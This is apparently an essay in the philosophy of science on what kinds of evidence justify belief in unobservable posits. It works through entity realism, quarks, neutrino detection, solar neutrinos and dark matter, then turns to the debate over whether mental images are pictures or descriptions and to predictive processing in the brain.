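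In this experiment, physicists used electrons as equipment to look for quarks, whose existence was in doubt. Sidzińska emphasizes in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism* that Hacking did not regard electrons as a hypothesis that the experiment confirmed. Physicists design such equipment using a few "home truths" about electrons, such as their mass, charge and spin. Hacking's other main example was PEGGY II, a gun that fires electrons with their spins lined up. Physicists used it to show that one form of the weak nuclear force is not symmetric between left and right. Hacking expected the gun to keep working even if the current theory of electrons needed radical revision.

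It is less clear why this should persuade someone who doubts that electrons exist. Miller's *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?* distinguishes five arguments that Hacking might have been making. On one reading, physicists who use electrons cannot consistently deny that electrons exist. But Hacking noticed that the physicists could be wrong, and Miller adds that religious practice may commit people to believing in God without giving anyone else a reason to. On another reading, the physicists' success would be a miracle if there were no electrons. Hacking said that he was not inferring electrons from success, and this argument will not convince people who, like van Fraassen, reject such inferences. Still, this reading gives a doubter the most to think about. If electrons had no spin, nobody would expect a gun designed to line up their spins to produce an effect that depends on which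 way the spins point. The effect therefore helps distinguish electrons with spin from some alternatives, though it cannot rule out a different entity that responds to the gun in the same way.

### Inferring causes but not laws

In the same year, Nancy Cartwright drew a related distinction between causes and theoretical laws. She considered explaining the yellow leaves on her lemon tree by water that had collected around it. This explanation can be correct only if the water is there. In her view, molecules and electrons are also causes, so anyone who accepts an explanation that relies on them must accept that they exist. The same does not hold for theoretical laws, because they do not make anything happen. Physicists often use several incompatible sets of equations for one phenomenon, choosing whichever is convenient, but they do not accept rival causes in this way, because controlled experiments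 can show which cause is the right one.

Mayo (1986), in *Cartwright, Causality, and Coincidence*, replied that the point about the water is true but settles little, since we still have to find out whether a causal explanation is correct. Cartwright had argued that Perrin's values for Avogadro's number agreed too closely to be artefacts of his experiments. Mayo thought the agreement showed only that there was some real effect. She imagined photographs that always show a halo around a certain person's head. If the halo appears with different cameras and in different laboratories, a pinhole in the film box is not the cause, but a mirror or a stained-glass window still might be. To infer a particular cause, we need evidence with a high likelihood ratio in its favour, and Mayo concluded that we can get such evidence only by also accepting some laws about how the cause produces its effects.

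Egg (2012), in *Causal Warrant for Realism about Particle Physics*, defends a more modest version of Cartwright's view. He grants that every good explanation gives some reason to believe it, but thinks that a stronger "causal warrant" requires three further things:

- No other hypothesis agrees with the experimental results.
- What the explanation implies about observable things is true, within a clearly defined domain.
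- The explanation gives a concrete thing a property that we know what it would mean to change.

An electron's negative charge is a property of this kind, because we can say what altering it would mean, and experimenters can do something similar by using positrons instead. Obeying all of quantum electrodynamics, the current theory of electrons and light, is not a property of this kind, because nothing definite would count as altering it. So a person can have causal warrant for believing in the electron's charge and a weaker warrant for believing the theory.

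### What manipulation takes for granted

Many philosophers have objected that nobody can manipulate electrons without a theory of them. Alan Musgrave joked that believing in a thing while believing nothing else about it is like believing in hobgoblins with no idea what they do. Hacking meant his home truths to avoid this problem, but Margaret Morrison argued that they belong to larger theories and are not enough on their own. Sidzińska replies that experimenters can use a theory as a tool without thinking it true, and sometimes need very little theory. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis had no theory of infection, but he reduced deaths from childbed fever by getting doctors to wash "cadaveric particles", which we now call bacteria, off their hands.

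However, people have also got results by trying to manipulate things that do not exist. The philosopher Hasok Chang points out that Georg Ernst Stahl added phlogiston to substances and removed it again, with real effects, and that Count Rumford used mirrors to direct "frigorific rays", which were supposed to carry cold. Sidzińska answers that such people were acting on something real that they had misdescribed. She accepts that a successful manipulation then justifies realism only about "some unspecified entity (or entities)". This protects the criterion from counterexamples but makes it much less interesting, because Lavoisier could have made the same claim about caloric. A successful manipulation supports belief in a particular posit only if its success depends on properties that the posit's rivals lack.

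The criterion also leaves out anything too far away to manipulate. Hacking accepted this in 1989 and held that we can do no better than empirical adequacy for the posits of astronomers. Dudley Shapere objected that gravitational lenses, massive objects that bend the light passing them, have observable effects even though nobody can manipulate them. Sidzińska answers that manipulation is sufficient for calling something real but not necessary. That is more reasonable, but it means we cannot infer anything about distant objects from the fact that nobody has manipulated them, so it does not support Hacking's doubts about astronomy.

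The criterion also excludes different things as the available equipment changes. Miller lists neutrinos among the particles that Hacking's view leaves out, but by the late 1970s physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, were firing beams of neutrinos into iron to study what protons and neutrons are made of.

### Quarks

Quarks are a harder case because they seem to be permanently confined inside larger particles. No search has produced an isolated quark that other physicists could confirm. Murray Gell-Mann, who proposed quarks in 1964, expected this and wrote that a search would "help to reassure us of the non-existence of real quarks". According to Physics Today's *Science Fashions and Scientific Fact*, he regarded quarks as a mathematical convenience for classifying particles, which made him an instrumentalist about them.

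Physicists began to change their minds when they fired electrons at protons and found that some bounced off at wide angles, as if they had hit something small and hard inside. Comparing electrons with neutrinos then gave a test of the quarks' charges. How strongly an electron scatters depends on the square of the target's charge, whereas a neutrino is indifferent to electric charge. If matter contains equal numbers of quarks with charges of 2/3 and −1/3, the ratio between the two kinds of scattering should be, in suitable units,

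½ × (4/9 + 1/9) = 5/18

Experiments in the 1970s gave roughly this value.

Quarks are also supposed to have "colour", a property unrelated to visible colour that has three possible values and governs how quarks attract one another. Massimi (2004), in *Non-defensible Middle Ground for Experimental Realism*, argues that physicists cannot justify belief in coloured quarks by experiment alone. As Sidzińska explains the argument, several posits could cause the same experimental effects, so physicists can choose between them only if they have already chosen between rival theories.

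The best reply is to apply Egg's distinction to one property at a time. The scattering experiments support small constituents with fractional charges, whether or not those constituents have colour. Colour needs separate evidence, some of which comes from collisions in which an electron and a positron annihilate and produce quarks, which immediately form other particles. If each quark comes in three colours, this should happen three times as often as it would without colour, and the measured rate fits that prediction. Both inferences rely on a theory of how particles collide, so Massimi is right that experiments alone are not enough. But these inferences rely on much less than the full theory of quarks. Riordan (2004), in *The Brilliant Hallucination of Untested and Unmeasured Theory*, makes a similar distinction when he says that the existence of quarks has become a "scientific fact", although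 no general theory of them can be proved true in every case.

### The neutrino before anyone detected it

Physicists believed in the neutrino for more than twenty years before they detected it, so its history is a good test of what detection adds. In beta decay, a nucleus turns into a different nucleus and emits an electron. The nucleus has a definite energy before and after, so every electron from a given decay should carry away the same energy. Experimenters found a continuous range of energies instead. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unknown particle carries off the missing energy. Niels Bohr thought instead that energy might not be conserved inside the nucleus. Pauli was unsure of his idea and told a colleague that if the particles existed, it was hard to understand why nobody had observed them.

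In 1934 Enrico Fermi made Pauli's neutrino part of a quantitative theory of beta decay. The theory predicted, for example, that a nucleus could absorb one of the atom's own electrons and emit a neutrino, and in 1937 Luis Alvarez found that nuclei do absorb electrons. Most physicists came to believe in the neutrino on the strength of this theory. But in 1948 the physicist H. R. Crane wrote that some colleagues preferred to say that energy and momentum were apparently not conserved, and that the choice between the two views was perhaps "a matter of taste". Perrin had used the word "taste" about atoms in 1901.

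Egg thinks the doubters were reasonable. Nineteenth-century physicists had an immensely successful theory of electromagnetic waves, and they naturally assumed that these waves needed a medium, the ether, which turned out not to exist. Similarly, there might have been no particle carrying the energy missing from beta decay. Physicists had also measured how the nucleus recoils when it decays, but in 1946 Bruno Pontecorvo pointed out that their interpretation of the recoil assumed, contrary to Bohr's idea, that energy and momentum are conserved in each decay. Pontecorvo asked for evidence of something that neutrinos do after leaving the nucleus.

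Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan detected the neutrino in 1956. They looked for a reaction in which a proton absorbs a neutrino (strictly, an antineutrino), turns into a neutron and emits a positron. The positron and the neutron each set off a further process, so the detector registers two pulses in quick succession. Each proton has an effective target area of only about 10⁻⁴³ square centimetres, so a neutrino would typically cross some 160 light years of water before a proton absorbed it. Reines and Cowan therefore put their detector beside a nuclear reactor, which should produce neutrinos in enormous numbers. They recorded significantly more double pulses when the reactor was on than when it was off.

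A critic could say that protons sometimes turn into neutrons spontaneously, if energy is not conserved, but that would not explain why switching on the reactor makes it happen more often. Reines and Cowan did further tests to rule out ordinary products of the reactor, such as gamma rays and neutrons, as the cause. The critic could also suggest an unknown particle, which Egg calls a "meutrino". But this particle would have to come from the reactor, travel to the detector and convert protons there, so it would share the properties the experiment was meant to establish.

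According to Egg, neither realists who rely on inference to the best explanation nor constructive empiricists can account for the importance of this experiment. For the realists, Fermi's theory had already put the neutrino beyond reasonable doubt, and for the empiricists, the theory already seemed empirically adequate. Egg concludes that detection supplied a different kind of warrant. But likelihoods alone can explain the experiment's importance. If Bohr's supporters borrowed Fermi's formulas for the electrons, they could expect much the same results from decaying nuclei as Pauli's supporters did, so more measurements of that sort would hardly have distinguished the two ideas. Nothing in Bohr's idea implied that a reactor should affect protons some metres away. Like starting the rat from a new place in the maze, the reactor experiment tested a case where the rival hypotheses led to different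 expectations.

### The Sun's missing neutrinos

Physicists could now look for the neutrinos from the Sun's core that Chomsky used in his comparison with linguistics. Raymond Davis built a detector nearly a mile underground in the Homestake gold mine in South Dakota, where the rock kept out most cosmic rays. It was a tank containing about 615 tonnes of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid with plenty of chlorine in it. When a neutrino strikes a nucleus of chlorine-37, it can produce radioactive argon:

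ν + ³⁷Cl → ³⁷Ar + e⁻

Every couple of months, Davis flushed the argon out of the tank with helium and counted the atoms as they decayed.

John Bahcall calculated how many there should be from a model of the Sun. Physicists express the rate in solar neutrino units, where one unit is one reaction per second for every 10³⁶ target atoms. Later versions of the model predicted about 7.6 units. The tank held about 2.2 × 10³⁰ atoms of chlorine-37, so the expected number of argon atoms per day was

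7.6 × 10⁻³⁶ × 2.2 × 10³⁰ × 86,400 ≈ 1.4

Over more than twenty years, Davis found an average of 2.56 units, or about one atom every two days, which was a third of what the model predicted.

To test whether he was losing argon, Davis added known amounts to the tank, and he recovered nearly all of it. Detectors in Japan, Italy and Russia that worked on other principles later also found too few neutrinos.

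The solar model seemed more likely to be wrong. Most of the neutrinos Davis could detect should have come from a rare reaction involving boron-8, whose rate depends on roughly the 25th power of the temperature in the core. If the core were only 5 per cent cooler than Bahcall thought, the Sun would emit less than a third as many of these neutrinos. In the 1990s, however, astronomers used vibrations of the Sun's surface to work out the speed of sound inside it, and their results agreed closely with the model.

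That left the theory of the neutrino. The three types of neutrino are electron, muon and tau. The Sun's reactions produce only electron neutrinos, and Davis's detector could register only that type. According to the standard theory, neutrinos have no mass and cannot change type. But Pontecorvo and Vladimir Gribov had suggested in 1969 that they might change type on the way from the Sun, which would explain the shortage.

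The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada could test this because it used a thousand tonnes of heavy water. In heavy water the nucleus of each hydrogen atom is a deuteron, a proton joined to a neutron. Of the neutrinos arriving from the Sun, only electron neutrinos can turn the neutron into a proton, but all three types can split the deuteron. All three can also knock an electron forwards, though muon and tau neutrinos do so about 15 per cent as often as electron neutrinos.

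In 2001 the Sudbury physicists reported a flux of 1.75 million electron neutrinos per square centimetre per second from the boron reaction. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan had measured 2.32 million from collisions with electrons. If every neutrino had been of the electron type, the two figures should have agreed. The excess of 0.57 million implied about 0.57/0.154 ≈ 3.7 million neutrinos of the other types, and so a total of about 5.4 million. In 2002 the Sudbury physicists published a direct measurement of the total, from split deuterons:

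| Boron-8 neutrinos reaching the Earth | Flux (millions per cm² per second) |
|---|---|
| Electron type, measured | 1.76 |
| All three types, measured | 5.09 |
| All three types, predicted by the solar model | 5.05 |

The solar model had been right about the number of neutrinos, and the theory of the neutrino had been wrong.

Davis's measurement of solar neutrinos was accurate, and it was more direct and concrete than anything astronomers could learn from sunlight. Yet for thirty years it seemed to count against a model of the sun that was essentially correct. A likelihood depends on every assumption used to calculate it, and Bahcall had wrongly assumed that neutrinos do not change type on their way to Earth. Interpreting low-level evidence requires a theory of how that evidence reaches the investigator, and this theory may be less secure than the one being tested.

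### Whether detectors observe the Sun's core

Physicists often said that they were observing the centre of the Sun. In *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy*, Shapere (1982) tried to explain why scientists use the word "observe" much more broadly than philosophers do. Energy that leaves the core as light takes many thousands of years to reach the Sun's surface, because matter repeatedly absorbs and re-emits it. Neutrinos escape at once and reach Earth about eight minutes later. In Shapere's view, we directly observe a thing when a suitable receptor receives information from it without interference on the way. Background knowledge determines what counts as a suitable receptor and what counts as interference. Davis observed the core by this standard, but only his instruments by van Fraassen's.

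*Shapere on Observation* objects that this definition is absolute, while the examples are matters of probability. A neutrino could interact with something on its way out of the Sun, but is very unlikely to. *Shapere on Observation* finds only one plausible basis for the distinction, how much the information changes in transit, and argues that even this is not enough.

The Sudbury result makes the difficulty worse. About two-thirds of the boron neutrinos reach the Earth as a different type, so the information about their type changes on the way, and physicists' background knowledge in 1982 did not include this. The neutrinos still carry good information about the direction they came from. It is therefore better to ask what we can learn about the core from a detector, and how reliably, than whether the detector lets us observe the core.

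### Dark matter

Dark matter is in some ways where the neutrino was before 1956. Astronomers posit it to explain several effects of gravity. A star that orbits a galaxy at a distance r, with a mass M inside its orbit, should have a speed v given approximately by

v² = GM/r

where G is the gravitational constant. Beyond most of a galaxy's visible matter, M should stop growing and speeds should fall. But from the 1970s Vera Rubin and other astronomers found that speeds stay roughly constant, which means that M must keep growing in proportion to r. Clusters of galaxies also bend light more than their visible matter can explain. And the pattern of slightly hotter and colder patches in the radiation left over from the early universe fits a model with about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter.

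These effects occur on very different scales, but astronomers use a theory of gravity to interpret all of them. If that theory is wrong, there may be no missing matter. In 1983 Mordehai Milgrom proposed a change to the laws of motion or gravity that predicts the rotation of many galaxies very well, though it has had much more trouble with clusters and the early universe. The Bullet Cluster, a pair of clusters that have passed through each other, is better evidence for deciding between these explanations. Most of its ordinary matter is hot gas, which slowed down in the collision, but the bending of light shows that most of the mass kept moving with the galaxies. This is what dark matter theories predict, while theories without dark matter need an extra assumption to explain it.

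No laboratory has made a confirmed detection of dark matter particles. One of the most sensitive detectors, LUX-ZEPLIN, uses ten tonnes of liquid xenon in the cavern at Homestake where Davis's tank once stood. In December 2025 its physicists reported that they had searched 417 days of data for relatively light dark matter particles and found none, though they did find signs of boron-8 neutrinos from the Sun.

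Philosophers disagree about whether realists should already believe in dark matter. Simon Allzén argued in 2021 that dark matter creates a puzzle for those who believe in whatever best explains the evidence. If they already believe in it, a later detection can give them no further reason to do so, yet physicists have spent decades trying to detect it. This is close to Egg's complaint about the neutrino. The problem is serious for people who treat belief as all or nothing, but someone who thinks dark matter very probable can still become more confident if physicists detect it.

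Niels Martens argues in *Dark Matter Realism* (2022) that we should not yet be realists about dark matter. He thinks the trouble is a lack of content more than a lack of evidence. Physicists have put so few limits on what dark matter might be that it is unclear what a realist would be believing in, or even whether it is a form of matter. He compares the concept to that of the gene in its early days. The comparison shows how much a realist could reasonably claim. In 1917 Morgan could say where a gene was but not what it was made of, and astronomers can similarly use the bending of light to map where the unseen mass is. They have good reason to believe that something is there, but very little reason so far to believe in any particular candidate for what it is.

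## Theories of the mind that predict the same behaviour

Psychologists who study mental imagery, like astronomers who study dark matter, can measure the effects of something without being able to say what it is. Most people can picture a familiar room or imagine turning an object round, so something in the mind must hold the information they use. In one theory this *representation* is like a picture, with its parts arranged roughly as the parts of the scene are. In another it is a description made up of abstract statements, called *propositions*, such as that the lamp is to the left of the door. In the 1970s psychologists tried to choose between the theories by measuring how quickly people answered questions, until one psychologist argued that no behavioural evidence could ever settle the question.

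### Turning objects in the mind

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the two objects had the same shape, and their orientations differed by 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so that nobody could find the answer by looking for a feature that only one object had. The adults pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as quickly as they could without making mistakes.

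The eight people tested were wrong only 3.2 per cent of the time. When the objects had the same shape and faced the same way, people took about one second to answer. The time rose in a straight line with the angle between the objects, reaching four to six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. All eight said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other. Shepard and Metzler calculated that the average speed of this imagined turning was roughly 60 degrees a second.

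Some pairs differed by a turn in the plane of the page, which tilts a drawing but leaves its lines otherwise unchanged. Others differed by a turn in depth, which changes the lengths of the lines and the angles between them. People were no slower with the turns in depth, so whatever they were turning was apparently not a copy of the flat drawing.

Roger Shepard took the result as evidence that some thinking is irreducibly spatial, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy other researchers soon challenged him. Stephen Kosslyn developed the most explicit picture theory. In a computer model he built with Steven Shwartz, an image is a set of points that mark an object's outline in a two-dimensional space, rather like the display on a screen. Kosslyn used the idea of a display to explain why people take longer to find details in an image they imagine as small, and longer to shift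 their attention between places far apart in an image. He denied positing a literal picture in the head.

### Anderson's construction

Anderson (1978) pointed out in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that a representation predicts nothing by itself. A mental picture affects behaviour only once some process makes, changes or reads it. Experiments therefore test a representation and its processes together, and a theorist who changes the representation can change the processes to keep the same predictions.

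He divided the processes into three kinds. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal representation I. Transformation, T, turns one internal representation into another. Decoding, D, turns an internal representation into a response. Suppose that a first theory specifies all of these, and that a second theory uses a different kind of representation. Let f be a function that translates each representation in the first theory into one in the second. Anderson required three things of it:

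- f never translates two different representations into the same one.
- There is a definite procedure, f⁻¹, for translating back.
- For every stimulus, translating the second theory's encoding back gives the first theory's encoding, so f⁻¹(E\*(S)) = E(S), where E\* is encoding in the second theory.

The second theory can then have the processes

T\* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹ and D\* = D ∘ f⁻¹

which one reads from right to left. To transform a representation, the second theory translates it back, applies the first theory's process, and translates the result forward. To produce a response, it translates back and applies the first theory's decoding. If T turns I into J, then

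T\*(f(I)) = f(T(f⁻¹(f(I)))) = f(T(I)) = f(J)

so the two theories stay in step and end with the same response.

Suppose people see a square divided into quarters, three filled and one empty, and have to say which corner would be empty after a quarter turn clockwise. In the picture theory, the mind holds a copy of the pattern and turns it. In the description theory, the mind holds only the name of the empty corner. If the top right is empty, the mind translates "top right" into the pattern, turns the pattern, and translates the result into "bottom right". The two theories therefore always predict the same answer. But if the description recorded only that three quarters were filled, it would be the same for all four patterns and no process could recover which corner was empty, which is why Anderson needed the first condition.

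The second theory also predicts the same reaction times, because it has a step for every step in the first. This requires the mind to do two translations and the first theory's process in the time that the first theory allows for that process alone. Anderson assumed that this was possible, since nobody knew enough about the brain to rule it out.

### What the imitation costs

If the mind really carried out the translated process, turning "top right" into a pattern, rotating the pattern and turning it back into words, it would contain a picture after all, and someone who believed in mental pictures could accept the theory. In a real rival theory, the mind has to go straight from one description to the next. In the example, it could use the rule that the empty corner moves one place clockwise. Anderson's proof doesn't guarantee a simple rule of this kind, but he thought there usually was one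 in practice. In his example for letters, the description of an R lists its lines, their lengths, the angles between them and the direction in which the whole letter points. To rotate the letter, the mind needs to change only that direction, a little at a time.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. One of the five fallacies he listed was the assumption that a reversible function connects the states of rival theories. This assumption is a serious restriction because theories of memory often include the loss of information, and two theories may differ about what is lost. If images blur with time while descriptions lose one statement after another, the two theories predict different mistakes, and behaviour can distinguish them. Anderson could answer that someone might invent a description that loses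 information exactly as a blurred picture does, but that would be a new theory, and the evidence would still count against the old one.

Pylyshyn, who favoured descriptions over pictures, objected that two theories can produce all the same outputs and still differ in how well they explain them. Suppose one theory calculates a person's reaction time from an equation, while in another it reflects the number of steps the mind takes. Even if both give the right times, he thought any psychologist would prefer the second. He called theories "weakly equivalent" if they produce the same outputs and "strongly equivalent" if they also go through the same steps. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he regarded "relative complexity evidence" as the main evidence for choosing between programs that behave alike. This is evidence about which problems take people longer, which suggests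 how many steps each one requires.

This is a good reply to the claim that we can learn nothing from behaviour about what happens between stimulus and response, but it helps less with the choice between pictures and descriptions. Neither theory explains by itself why larger turns take longer. A description could change from "upright" to "upside down" in one step, and a computer can turn a stored picture through any angle in one step. Defenders of either theory have to add the assumption that the mind makes the turn gradually, and Anderson was right that this assumption is no more arbitrary in one theory than in the other. Shepard and Metzler's straight line is therefore strong evidence for a gradual process but weak evidence about what kind of representation the process works on.

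Anderson thought behaviour could show more when researchers compared different tasks. Lynn Cooper and Peter Podgorny had found that people recognized polygons with 24 points as quickly as polygons with six, whereas complexity does seem to slow people down when they match verbal material. A theory with a single kind of representation could predict this difference only by supposing that people match verbal material more slowly than they could, which Anderson called "outrageously inefficient". He doubted the experiment because the wrong answers for the complex polygons also had more points out of place, so people could have spotted them while remembering a smaller part of the shape. He thought better experiments of this kind might show that the mind has two codes, but he didn't think they could show that one of them was pictorial.

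The theorem correctly shows that an imitation exists for any one theory, but it doesn't show how probable that imitation was beforehand. An imitation that needs a special adjustment for each new task has a low prior probability, because it has to get many unrelated things right by luck. Anderson replied to both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). His original paper had allowed that physiological evidence might settle the matter, since he wrote that it would not be possible to identify the internal representation "barring decisive physiological data".

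### Images and what people know

Pylyshyn had worked out a different explanation of the behaviour by the time brain scanners could supply such data. In *Mental imagery*, Pylyshyn (2002) argued that people asked to imagine something take this as a request to simulate what they would see if it were really happening. They know that it takes longer to look from one end of a real map to the other than between two neighbouring towns, so they take longer when they imagine doing it. On this view, the timings come from what people know about the world, often without realizing it, and are little evidence of how the mind stores an image.

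Pylyshyn illustrated the point with a box that emits short and long pulses in a regular pattern. Pairs of short pulses usually come before single short pulses, except after one particular combination. An engineer could study the box's wiring without finding out why. The pulses are Morse code for English words, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box transmitted another language, the pattern would change even though the wiring stayed the same. Pylyshyn therefore proposed that if a pattern in people's behaviour changes when their beliefs or aims change, it does not come from the fixed machinery of the mind. He argued that the results on scanning mental images do change in this way, so they do not come from that machinery.

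Pylyshyn's explanation works less well for Shepard and Metzler's experiment. People there had to answer a question about shape as fast as they could, without being asked to imagine anything turning, so they had no reason to simulate a slow rotation if there was a quicker way to get the answer. But Pylyshyn had also found that the speed of mental rotation depends on how complicated people take a figure to be, rather than on its geometry, which is hard to explain if the mind simply turns a picture as a whole.

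The philosopher Peter Slezak found a more direct test. He asked people to memorize simple shapes, imagine them turned 90 degrees clockwise, and say what they looked like. Each turned shape resembles something familiar, which people see immediately if they turn the page. None of them could see it in their mental images. Yet they remembered the shapes well enough to draw them, and they recognized the resemblance once they turned the drawings. If the mind contained a picture that the visual system could inspect, turning that picture should have worked as well as turning the paper.

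This behavioural evidence discriminates between the theories far better than reaction times do, but it doesn't quite refute the picture theory. Mary Peterson found that between 30 and 65 per cent of people could reinterpret the parts of some ambiguous figures in their images, though often not in the ways people do when looking at the figures. A defender can also say that images fade too fast for anyone to recognize a new shape in them. Pylyshyn complained that with each such addition the picture itself explains less. The same is true of Anderson's imitations, which can always match the results, but only by relying more and more on the processes.

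### Looking in the visual cortex

The brain's early visual areas are laid out like a map of the retina, so that neighbouring points in the eye send signals to neighbouring points in the cortex. Kosslyn saw that he could use this layout to look for the display. If these areas became active when people imagined things with their eyes closed, and the activity was arranged like the imagined scene, the display might literally exist.

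In 1995 Kosslyn and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they imagined objects at different sizes. Small images produced more activity towards the back of the visual cortex, and large images produced more activity further forward. The same pattern occurs when people look at small and large objects. They concluded that mental images are "depictive", meaning that the layout of the representation corresponds to the layout of what it represents.

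Pylyshyn accepted the measurements but rejected the conclusion drawn from them. According to the picture theory, people find details faster in a large image because a larger display is easier to read. The scans had shown that a large image was in a different place, but not that it took up more room. He wrote that the theory might have gained some support if a larger image had occupied a larger region. As it was, the finding had no bearing on the reaction times that had led people to posit a display.

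He also thought that researchers were treating several separate questions as one. Visual areas might help with imagery even if they don't hold pictures, and the brain might store a picture without arranging it spatially. A computer file that contains a photograph, for example, usually isn't laid out in memory in the photograph's shape. Activity in visual areas is therefore only weak evidence about format, since it is compatible with both theories.

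Evidence from brain damage raised a further difficulty. Martha Farah and her colleagues described a woman who lost part of her field of view when surgeons removed a visual area on one side of her brain. Her mental images became narrower too, as one would expect if she had lost part of a display. Pylyshyn suggested that after nearly a year she had learned what the world now looked like to her, and was imagining it accordingly. That is possible, but it shows how hard it would be for any such patient to count against him. Other patients are a bigger problem for Kosslyn, because some people blinded by damage to the visual cortex can still form mental images. Blind people also show nearly all the reaction-time patterns that psychologists had attributed to visual images, so the mechanism may be spatial rather than visual.

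Pylyshyn went further and wrote that his objections would stand even if researchers found real coloured pictures on the visual cortex, and that biological data had no "privileged status" in deciding whether a psychological theory was true. This fits awkwardly with his remark that a larger region of activity might have helped the picture theory. But he can reasonably be read as saying that finding a picture in the brain would not show that people use it when they answer questions about their images. There is a picture on the retina, and knowing about it did not explain how people see. On this reading, evidence could still weaken his objection. It would lose most of its force if damaging the cortical picture changed people's answers in just the way that damaging a display should, and if what they knew about their own sight could not explain the change.

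He was also more tentative than his opponents sometimes supposed. His view was that imagery uses the same kind of representation as other thought, but he called this a "null hypothesis" and admitted that "in my heart of hearts" he did not believe it. He thought nobody had yet said clearly how the representations differed.

### What later scans found

Researchers have since trained computer programs to work out from a brain scan what a person is looking at. According to *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, several studies have found that programs trained only on people looking at things can also identify what people are imagining, at better than chance. This is good evidence that seeing and imagining produce partly similar brain activity. That similarity would be surprising if imagery were only ordinary reasoning about how things look, so it counts against the strongest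 form of Pylyshyn's null hypothesis. It is weaker evidence that imagery involves pictures, because two similar descriptions would also produce similar activity.

The studies disagree about where the similarity lies. Some find it in the early visual cortex, where Kosslyn's theory needs it, and others only in higher areas, which map the retina in less detail. This may be because the early areas are involved only when a task requires fine detail. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* describes a 2026 meta-analysis by Hawes and colleagues that combined 46 brain-imaging experiments. Imagining objects' locations activated an upper pathway on both sides of the brain, and imagining their appearance mainly activated a lower pathway on the left. The article also reports that in a 2023 study the direction of imagined lines was easier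 to detect in part of the parietal lobe, towards the top of the brain, than in the primary visual cortex.

Clinical cases also suggest that imagery does not require the early visual cortex. *Stronger Short-Term Memory, Larger Hippocampi and Area V1* cites one clinical study in which that area was unnecessary for imagery and a region lower down on the left was crucial. In healthy people, however, activity in the primary visual cortex usually goes with more vivid images, and the paper calls the disagreement unresolved. Both findings may be correct, because an area can be active during imagery without being needed for it. If they are, a display in the early visual cortex could at most be something some people use for some tasks, much less than Kosslyn had claimed.

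### People without images

About 4 per cent of people say that they cannot form mental images at will, a condition called *aphantasia*. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* notes that they do not report any trouble understanding language, which is puzzling for theories in which people understand a sentence by picturing what it describes.

The evidence is against the sceptical view that people with aphantasia have the same images as everyone else and only describe them differently. When most people imagine something bright, their pupils contract a little, as they would in front of a real light. *Missing images* reports that this contraction is weaker in people with aphantasia, and that imagining something has less influence on what they see next. They also remember fewer details of their own past, including details of time and place. Frightening stories affect them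 less than they affect other people, but frightening pictures affect them no less.

Pupils are useful here because people cannot contract them at will, even if they know that bright light makes pupils shrink. Pylyshyn's explanation in terms of what people know therefore has trouble with the result, while any theory in which imagery engages part of the visual system predicts it. This behavioural evidence supports the claim that visual imagery is a distinct process that some people largely lack, as many people had hoped brain scans would. It still doesn't show whether the process uses pictures, because a description could presumably trigger the same reflex.

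So the two sides were arguing about several posits under one name. There is good evidence that mental rotation is a gradual process and that imagery draws on mechanisms of vision. There is much weaker evidence for a display laid out like a picture and read by a "mind's eye". Neuroscientific evidence helped with the claim about vision, but it could not settle whether such a display exists until somebody said what a display would do that a description would not.

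### Prediction and error in the brain

The same difficulty affects a more ambitious theory, *predictive processing*. It holds that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. Higher areas send predictions down to lower ones, which send back only the *prediction error*, the difference between the prediction and the input they received. The higher areas then revise their predictions to reduce the error. If the input has a strength of 10 and the prediction was 8, the lower area sends up 2. If the prediction was right, it doesn't need to send anything. The theory posits two kinds of signal, and in most versions two kinds of neuron to carry them.

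In 1999 the neuroscientists Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard showed that a simulated network of this kind could explain why some neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer one that extends beyond the patch of the scene they cover. Lines in natural scenes usually continue past that patch, so a higher area predicts the longer line correctly and the neurons have little error to signal. Supporters have since applied the theory to illusions, attention, movement and mental illness.

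The length of this list does not persuade critics, because the theory can accommodate many different results. An expected sight should produce a weak response, since it causes little error. But the theory also says the brain can give some errors more weight than others, and supporters use this to explain why attention can strengthen the response to an expected sight. If the theory fits both weaker and stronger responses, neither is much evidence for it unless researchers fix the weights beforehand.

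Simpler mechanisms can also produce some of the same effects. Neurons tire when a stimulus is repeated, so a weak response to the fifth identical tone in a row may have nothing to do with prediction. Neighbouring neurons that inhibit one another could explain the weak response to long lines. In a case that closely resembles Anderson's construction, Michael Spratling showed in 2008 that one form of predictive processing is mathematically equivalent to a form of a rival theory, in which neurons compete to represent the input. The theories still differ about which neurons do which part of the calculation and what those neurons send to other areas.

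Researchers can distinguish some of these rival theories by choosing the right stimulus. Suppose a person repeatedly hears four identical tones followed by a different one, until they expect the different tone. Then, on one trial, the fifth tone is the same as the first four. A neuron fatigued by the repeated tone should respond weakly to it, but a neuron that signals prediction error should respond strongly, because the person expected a different tone. Researchers can also leave out an expected tone. Fatigue can't explain a response to the silence, but a rhythm set off by the earlier tones might.

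Deciding between Spratling's two theories requires evidence from inside the brain, because they make the same predictions about everything else. Researchers would have to record from the neurons that send signals up from one area to the next and find out whether those signals fade when a prediction is correct, as error signals should, or persist, as signals representing the input should. This is one of the few cases in which it is right to demand low-level evidence, because the theories differ at that level.

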